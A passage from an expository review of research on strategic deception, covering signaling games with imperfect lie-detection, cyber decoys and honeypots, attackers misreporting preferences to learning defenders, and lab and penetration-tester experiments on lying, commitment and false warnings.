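| 30% | Attacks all | −5.5 | Follows the test | −5.2 |
| 50% | Attacks none | 0.5 | Follows the test | −3.4 |
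| 80% | Attacks none | 0.2 | Attacks none | 0.2 |

If fewer than about 15 percent of the machines are decoys, real machines are so common that the attacker goes ahead even after a flag. Above about 73 percent, decoys are so common that he stays away even without a flag.

The test helps the defender at 20 percent because an attacker who would otherwise attack everything now leaves flagged machines alone. Out of 100 machines, the test wrongly flags 16 real ones, which saves the defender 11 each. It also correctly flags 16 decoys, and the defender misses out on 5 for each of those. The attacker gains too, because he avoids most of the decoys.

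Pawlick and Zhu found this mutual benefit with a weaker test, which flagged 80 percent of disguised machines and half of undisguised ones. The test helped the defender when 60 to 70 percent of the machines were real. When only half were real, it reduced the defender's payoff from 0.5 to about −2.

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu solve the general model in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018). The defender can make any machine look busy, as real ones normally do, or idle, as decoys normally do. The test detects the disguise, so it may also flag a real machine made to look idle.

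With the 80/20 test, the attacker can believe a machine's appearance when the test doesn't flag the machine and disbelieve it when the test does. He is then right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the defender disguises its machines. The defender's choice of appearances therefore doesn't matter, and making every machine look busy is an equilibrium.

The choice does matter if the test's two error rates differ. Suppose it flags 90 percent of disguised machines and 30 percent of undisguised ones. An attacker who followed it would be right about 90 percent of the disguised machines but only 70 percent of the others, so the defender would stop using disguises. The attacker could then ignore the flags and trust appearances completely, which would make disguises worthwhile again. Neither side can settle on a fixed plan, so they randomize. With the payoffs above, this test produces five regimes:

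| Share of decoys | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | Makes all machines look the same, busy or idle | Attacks all |
| 9–19% | Makes all look busy | Attacks all |
| 19–67% | Disguises some at random | Relies partly on the test |
| 67–83% | Makes all look idle | Attacks none |
| Above 83% | Makes all look the same, busy or idle | Attacks none |

For example, when 28 percent of the machines are decoys, the defender makes 53 percent of its decoys look busy and 9 percent of its real machines look idle. The attacker trusts the appearance of unflagged machines, but five times in six it disbelieves the appearance of flagged ones.

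A test that catches more lies but raises more false alarms makes the defender more truthful. If both kinds of mistake hurt the attacker equally, 75 percent of machines in the middle regime are undisguised under the 90/30 test, compared with only 25 percent under a test that flags 70 percent of disguised machines and 10 percent of undisguised ones. The added honesty does not itself help the attacker, because he already accounts for how often the defender disguises machines. He identifies 75 percent of machines correctly with either test and 80 percent with the balanced one. A balanced test was also always best for the receiver in numerical experiments by Pawlick and colleagues.

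Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, extend the approach to a state that can take any value in a range and a penalty for lying that grows with the size of the lie. In their equilibria, the receiver can work out the exact state in some parts of the range. In the other parts, the sender uses the same message for different states, and the receiver has a reason to investigate.

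### Attackers who lie back

To choose the best rule to commit to, a defender has to know what the attacker wants. Computer scientists have designed methods for learning this by trying different rules and observing which targets the attacker picks. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that the attacker can exploit such methods by pretending to have other preferences.

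In their example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. If an attack fails, both sides get 0. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker then expects 0.75 from either target, and under the usual assumption about ties he chooses A. The defender loses 0.25 on average.

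Now suppose that while the defender is learning, the attacker behaves as if both targets were worth 1 to him. The defender therefore divides its guard equally between them. The attacker then attacks A, as someone with those values might, and gets 1.5. The defender's average loss doubles to 0.5.

The defender's commitment makes this lie profitable. A defender free to respond would notice that every attack hits A and move its guard there. The committed defender keeps guarding B half the time because it believes this keeps the attacker from switching to B.

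Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker who can imitate any type can always do best by leading the defender to play its *maximin* strategy, which minimizes the defender's loss against the worst possible attacker. In the example, this is the equal split. The defender could have computed this strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so it gained nothing from learning.

The proof relies on the fact that no lie can make the defender accept a worse result than its maximin strategy guarantees. This guarantee sets a minimum level of protection for whichever target the attacker attacks. The maximin strategy can hold every target at its minimum at once, so the attacker can choose any of them. If this strategy leaves no target fully guarded or fully exposed, one of his best lies is to pretend that the game is zero-sum.

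To counter this, the defender can commit to a *policy*, which sets a rule for each type of attacker it might identify. Suppose only two types are possible, the true one and one who values both targets at 1. If the defender identifies the first type, it uses the original rule. If it identifies the second, it guards A 50 percent of the time and B 49 percent. An attacker who really values both equally will now choose B, so an impostor must also attack B to maintain the pretense. He gets only 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by behaving truthfully. If the attacker really is of the second type, the defender loses only 0.01 by using this policy.

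A defender cannot judge policies by their worst case alone, because no policy beats the maximin strategy against an attacker whose interests really are completely opposed to the defender's. Gan and colleagues divide the defender's payoff against each attacker type by what it would get if that type were truthful, and maximize the lowest ratio. For a finite list of types, they give an efficient method for finding the best policy, under which every type does best by being truthful. If the list is infinite or unknown, they suggest a shortcut in which the defender randomly chooses which of the tied targets to steer the attacker toward, so he can't count on the one he wants.

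In their random games, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation when all the types were randomly generated. When they added a zero-sum type that the others could imitate, the loss became large, and the best policy recovered most of it. Their model assumes that the attacker keeps imitating another type after the defender has chosen its rule. If he switched to his true favorite, he could gain more for a while, but he would reveal that he had been pretending.

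The same problem arises outside security. Online shops that learn what each customer will pay are leaders in this sense, and a customer can refuse an acceptable price now to get a lower one later. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) studies games in which the two sides take turns. If the leader can commit only to moves that aren't randomized, a follower who misreports his payoffs can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. The follower can also find his best lie efficiently, even when the leader randomizes.

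## Do people in experiments behave as the models predict?

Most of the models assume that receivers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that senders plan accordingly. Experimenters test this by paying people to play the games. The stakes are usually small, but they can control what each player knows, which is rarely possible in a real conflict.

### Do senders know how to use commitment?

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) turned the prosecutor's problem into a game with colored balls. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver guesses the color and earns $2 for a correct guess. The sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red.

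Before the draw, the sender announces how often it will send "red", "blue" or a blank message for each color of ball. The computer follows this rule with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, and both players know the probability. Otherwise, it follows a choice the sender makes secretly after seeing the ball. Senders can lie in one version of the game, while in the other they can only tell the truth or send the blank message.

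With full commitment and a Bayesian receiver who breaks ties in the sender's favor, three possible rules give these average earnings:

| Sender's rule | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Always "red" | $0 | $1.33 |
| "Red" for every red ball and half the blue ones | $1.33 | $1.33 |
| "Red" for red balls only | $0.67 | $2.00 |

Commitment should have opposite effects in the two versions. The receiver does not believe a sender who can lie unless the sender is bound by its rule, so commitment lets this sender convey more. Without commitment, a sender who cannot lie ends up revealing the colour, because the receiver takes a blank message to mean blue (an effect called unravelling). Commitment lets this sender convey less, by promising to send blanks for all the red balls and half the blue ones.

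The working paper, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), reports results for 384 students at New York University. Each played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten. The next table measures how much senders revealed, by the correlation between the ball's color and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make:

| Chance that the announced rule applies | 20% | 80% | 100% |
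|---|---|---|---|
| Senders can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Senders can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Senders cannot lie: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Senders cannot lie: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Results in both versions moved in the predicted direction, but senders who could not lie reduced what they revealed by only about a quarter of the predicted amount. With full commitment, the correlation was more than twice as high when senders could not lie, even though the models predict that the two versions would be equally informative.

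Senders also broke their announced rules when they had the chance, as the theory predicts. When the rule applied 80 percent of the time and lying was possible, the announced rules had an average correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.02 for the secret choices. Receivers seem to have expected this. Their guesses depended strongly on the announced rule when it always applied, and hardly at all when it applied 20 percent of the time.

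Fréchette and colleagues trace much of the gap between the two versions to what they call *commitment blindness*, in which some senders announced the same rule they would have used without commitment. At 80 percent commitment, this describes 30 percent of the strategies when senders could lie and 33 percent when they could not. Those who could lie announced "red" for every ball, which conveyed nothing, while those who could not lie revealed every red ball, which conveyed nearly everything. A dislike of lying cannot explain both mistakes, because it would have made the senders who could lie more informative.

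The table of earnings shows that a fully committed sender who makes the mistake of always saying "red" gives up $1.33 per round, while the receiver does no worse than under the sender's best rule.

The students had time to learn, and the screen showed receivers the announced rule, so the experiment is a good test of whether people understand commitment when they have it. It does not test whether senders would follow their announced rule voluntarily, because the computer enforced it. Designing a rule may also be harder than recognizing a good one. In an experiment by Nguyen (2017) that Fréchette and colleagues describe, senders picked from a short list of rules, and a large share chose the best one given how receivers behaved.

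### Do receivers treat silence as bad news?

Unravelling depends on receivers assuming the worst about anyone who withholds evidence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game where senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, but without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld information.

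The experimenters also asked senders and receivers what they believed. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld. Receivers' choices fitted their own stated beliefs, so their mistake lay at least partly in what they inferred from silence.

Suppose sellers' goods are equally likely to have any score from 1 to 10, and buyers assume a silent seller's goods are average, worth 5.5. Sellers with scores from 1 to 5 then stay silent. Their goods are worth 3 on average, so buyers overpay by 2.5 on average. If buyers learn the score after each purchase, they can lower their offer to 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 then have a reason to disclose, and unravelling begins.

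This may be why silence caused so little trouble in the urn game. After many rounds of feedback, senders who could not lie and had almost no commitment revealed nearly everything (a correlation of 0.90). A game with two colors is also easier to figure out than most markets. Fréchette and colleagues cite two field studies in which unravelling failed, Mathios (2000) on nutrition labels and Jin and Leslie (2003) on restaurants' hygiene grades.

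### Can someone tell the truth in order to deceive?

A sender who expects not to be believed can try to mislead by telling the truth. Sutter (2009) looked for such senders by asking them, after they had sent a message, whether they thought the receiver would follow it. About 30 percent of senders had told the truth and said they expected the receiver to do the opposite.

People may not answer that question honestly, so in *Who's the deceiver?*, Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024) added a second game. In the first game, the sender knows how much each of two options would pay both players and tells the receiver, truthfully or not, which one is better for the receiver. The receiver, who knows nothing about the payments, then chooses an option. The second game has the same payments and messages, but the sender's message determines the option, so strategy can't explain why a sender picks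 the selfish one.

The experiment involved 593 senders and 593 receivers, whom the researchers recruited online in the United States. Senders had one of three sets of payments:

| Sender's gain if the receiver chooses wrongly | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| 5p | 5p | 50.5% |
| 5p | 50p | 35.0% |
| 50p | 50p | 60.2% |

Most senders in every group expected the receiver to follow their message. They lied less often when a lie did the receiver more harm, but the size of the receiver's loss would not have mattered if they had cared only about money. This supports models in which lying has a cost for the sender, though it suggests that the cost depends on the harm as well as the size of the lie.

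The second game changed how the researchers classified many senders. Of the 68 who told the truth and said they expected disbelief, 27 were also honest in the second game, so they were probably just pessimistic about being believed. Another 69 lied but said they expected the receiver to do the opposite, as if they had meant to help. Of these, 51 chose the selfish option in the second game, which suggests their stated expectation was an excuse. Overall, 62.5 percent of senders seem to have intended to deceive, compared with 49.1 percent by Sutter's method.

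The researchers count a sender as a deceiver if they told the truth in the first game, said they expected the receiver to believe them, and then chose selfishly in the second. This classification assumes that people's motives do not change between the two games. The 56 senders who met these criteria may have hidden their intentions, as the researchers think, but some may have changed their minds. The experiment took about three minutes, and for many senders only 5p was at stake.

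Most senders who told the truth in the hope of being disbelieved would have helped the receiver by mistake, because about 87 percent of receivers followed the message. On average, receivers thought that about two thirds of senders told the truth, but only 51 percent did, so following the message was hardly better than tossing a coin. Receivers had little chance to work this out, because they played only once, got no feedback and did not know that the two sides' interests conflicted.

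### Do false warnings deter people?

A defender's best warning rule includes as many false warnings as possible without leading the attacker to ignore warnings. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, tested a defense algorithm that uses deceptive signals in an online game where participants played the attackers in a simulated insider attack. Participants attacked far more often than perfectly rational players would have.

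The theory is fragile here because this rule leaves the attacker indifferent between attacking and staying away after a warning, and the model assumes that he stays away. If he attacked anyway, he would lose nothing on average, but the defender would lose the entire benefit of its warnings.

In the earlier example of a target guarded half the time, a more cautious defender could give false warnings on a quarter of the unguarded days instead of half. Only one warning in five would then be false, and the attacker would expect to lose 0.4 by ignoring a warning. But even if he obeyed every warning, he would stay away on only 62.5 days out of 100 instead of 75.

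The high attack rate does not by itself show whether people enjoy taking risks or misjudge how often the warnings are false. A general taste for risk seems unlikely, because participants tended to avoid risk in *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception*, which tested another kind of defensive deception. The cause matters to the defender because people who misjudge the warnings may learn from experience, while people who like risk need a stronger deterrent.

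The researchers have since tried to tailor the warnings to the people receiving them. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, propose a scheme that personalizes its signals using a model of human cognition, whereas the standard algorithm has a fixed rate of deception. Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023) developed another algorithm, Confusion Signaling, because uncertainty about information that people process in real time can make deceptive signals less effective.

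### Do decoys still work on attackers who have been warned?

The closest test of whether a defense still works when attackers know about it involved professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to find weaknesses by breaking into their networks. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyzed the work of 123 testers with an average of almost eight years' experience in computer security.

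Each tester spent a day attacking their own copy of a network with 50 real machines. For about half of the testers, the network also contained 50 decoys. These looked like real machines in a scan, but every attempt to break into them failed. The experimenters told some testers in each group that there might be deception on the network.

| | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
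|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of testers | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Average detected attacks on real machines through a known Windows flaw | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Average successful break-ins reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Testers who copied valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Testers who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successful break-ins. (The paper also gives an overall average of 1.4 for testers with decoys, which does not fit the averages of 2.3 and 1.9 for the two groups.) The difference in how many testers copied files narrowly missed statistical significance.

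The decoys also worked as an alarm. Every tester who faced them, including those who knew deception was possible, set off at least one decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work even better when attackers know about them, but the evidence for this is weaker. Testers who faced decoys and had been warned of possible deception made the fewest detected attacks through the Windows flaw. However, they differed significantly only from testers who had neither decoys nor a warning, and that comparison cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the decoys.

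The results were mixed when comparing the two groups that faced decoys. Testers who had been warned aimed one common attack tool at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for those who had not. They also first contacted a decoy after 12 minutes instead of 21, perhaps because they were looking for the deception. However, only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who had not been warned. The researchers treat both results as signs that the warning held the testers back. But fewer login attempts could also mean that the warning helped testers avoid traps, although the researchers found no evidence of this in the other alerts.

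Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys, reporting, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." Some testers who had been warned about deception blamed it for their failures even when there were no decoys, but the warning alone had no statistically significant effect.

Testers who had not been told about the decoys often kept repeating attacks that failed. In earlier pilot studies, uninformed participants doubted their tools and their own skills before they doubted the network. Bayes' rule helps explain this, because someone who assigns zero probability to decoys will keep looking for other explanations however many attacks fail.

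The experiment does not test the stronger assumption in the game theory models, that the attacker knows the defender's rule. The testers were told only that deception was possible, not that half of the machines were decoys or that no attack on a decoy could succeed. With that information, a tester could have given up on a suspicious machine much sooner. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect that telling attackers too much would make decoys less effective.

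The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. More than half of the testers said their usual jobs last a week or longer, and nobody faced real consequences for getting caught. That may have made them less careful. But the decoys were simple, and more realistic ones might have been harder to recognize.

*The Moonraker Study* (2020) tested another kind of deception, which gave false responses to some of the commands that participants typed. The false responses also stopped people from completing an attack and left them more confused. None of the participants knew about the deception, so the experiment is evidence that deception can slow attackers down, but not that it still does so once they know about it.

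### Who gains when people reason imperfectly?

Receivers in the urn game did not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but most consistently guessed red once the evidence for red passed a personal threshold. Some wanted stronger evidence than a Bayesian would, so a rule that made red and blue equally likely after a "red" message would not have persuaded them.

Fréchette and colleagues used the receivers' actual choices to calculate what a fully committed sender should have done. When lying was possible, the best rule was to label about 37 percent of blue balls "red" instead of half of them, which gives a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. A receiver who followed every message would then earn $1.50 per round on average instead of $1.33. Demanding strong evidence can therefore benefit receivers as a group, if senders respond by being more honest.

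The senders in the experiment did not respond that way, and receivers also made mistakes that cost them money. With full commitment and lying allowed, the correlation between the ball's color and the receivers' guesses was 0.22. It would have been 0.34 for a perfect Bayesian who saw the same messages.

In ordinary cheap talk, people tend to believe too much. Fréchette and colleagues cite an experiment by Cai and Wang (2006) in which senders revealed more information than the theory predicts and receivers trusted messages more than they should in theory. The receivers' trust helps a sender who lies, but the senders' extra honesty helps the receivers, so either side can end up better off.

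In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2019), a sender and a receiver interact over several periods, one of which matters more than the others. Senders who wanted to mislead the receiver often built trust by telling the truth until the key period, then exploited it by lying. They did this much more often than in the equilibrium prediction, and it gave them a higher expected payoff.

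The experiment's results fit a model in which three quarters of people reason coarsely about how others behave. For example, a receiver might judge a sender by its average honesty over all periods. If the sender tells the truth nine times and lies the tenth time, when it matters most, this receiver sees only a one in ten chance of a lie in the tenth period. A fully rational receiver would realize that a sender who wants to mislead has good reason to be honest until then.
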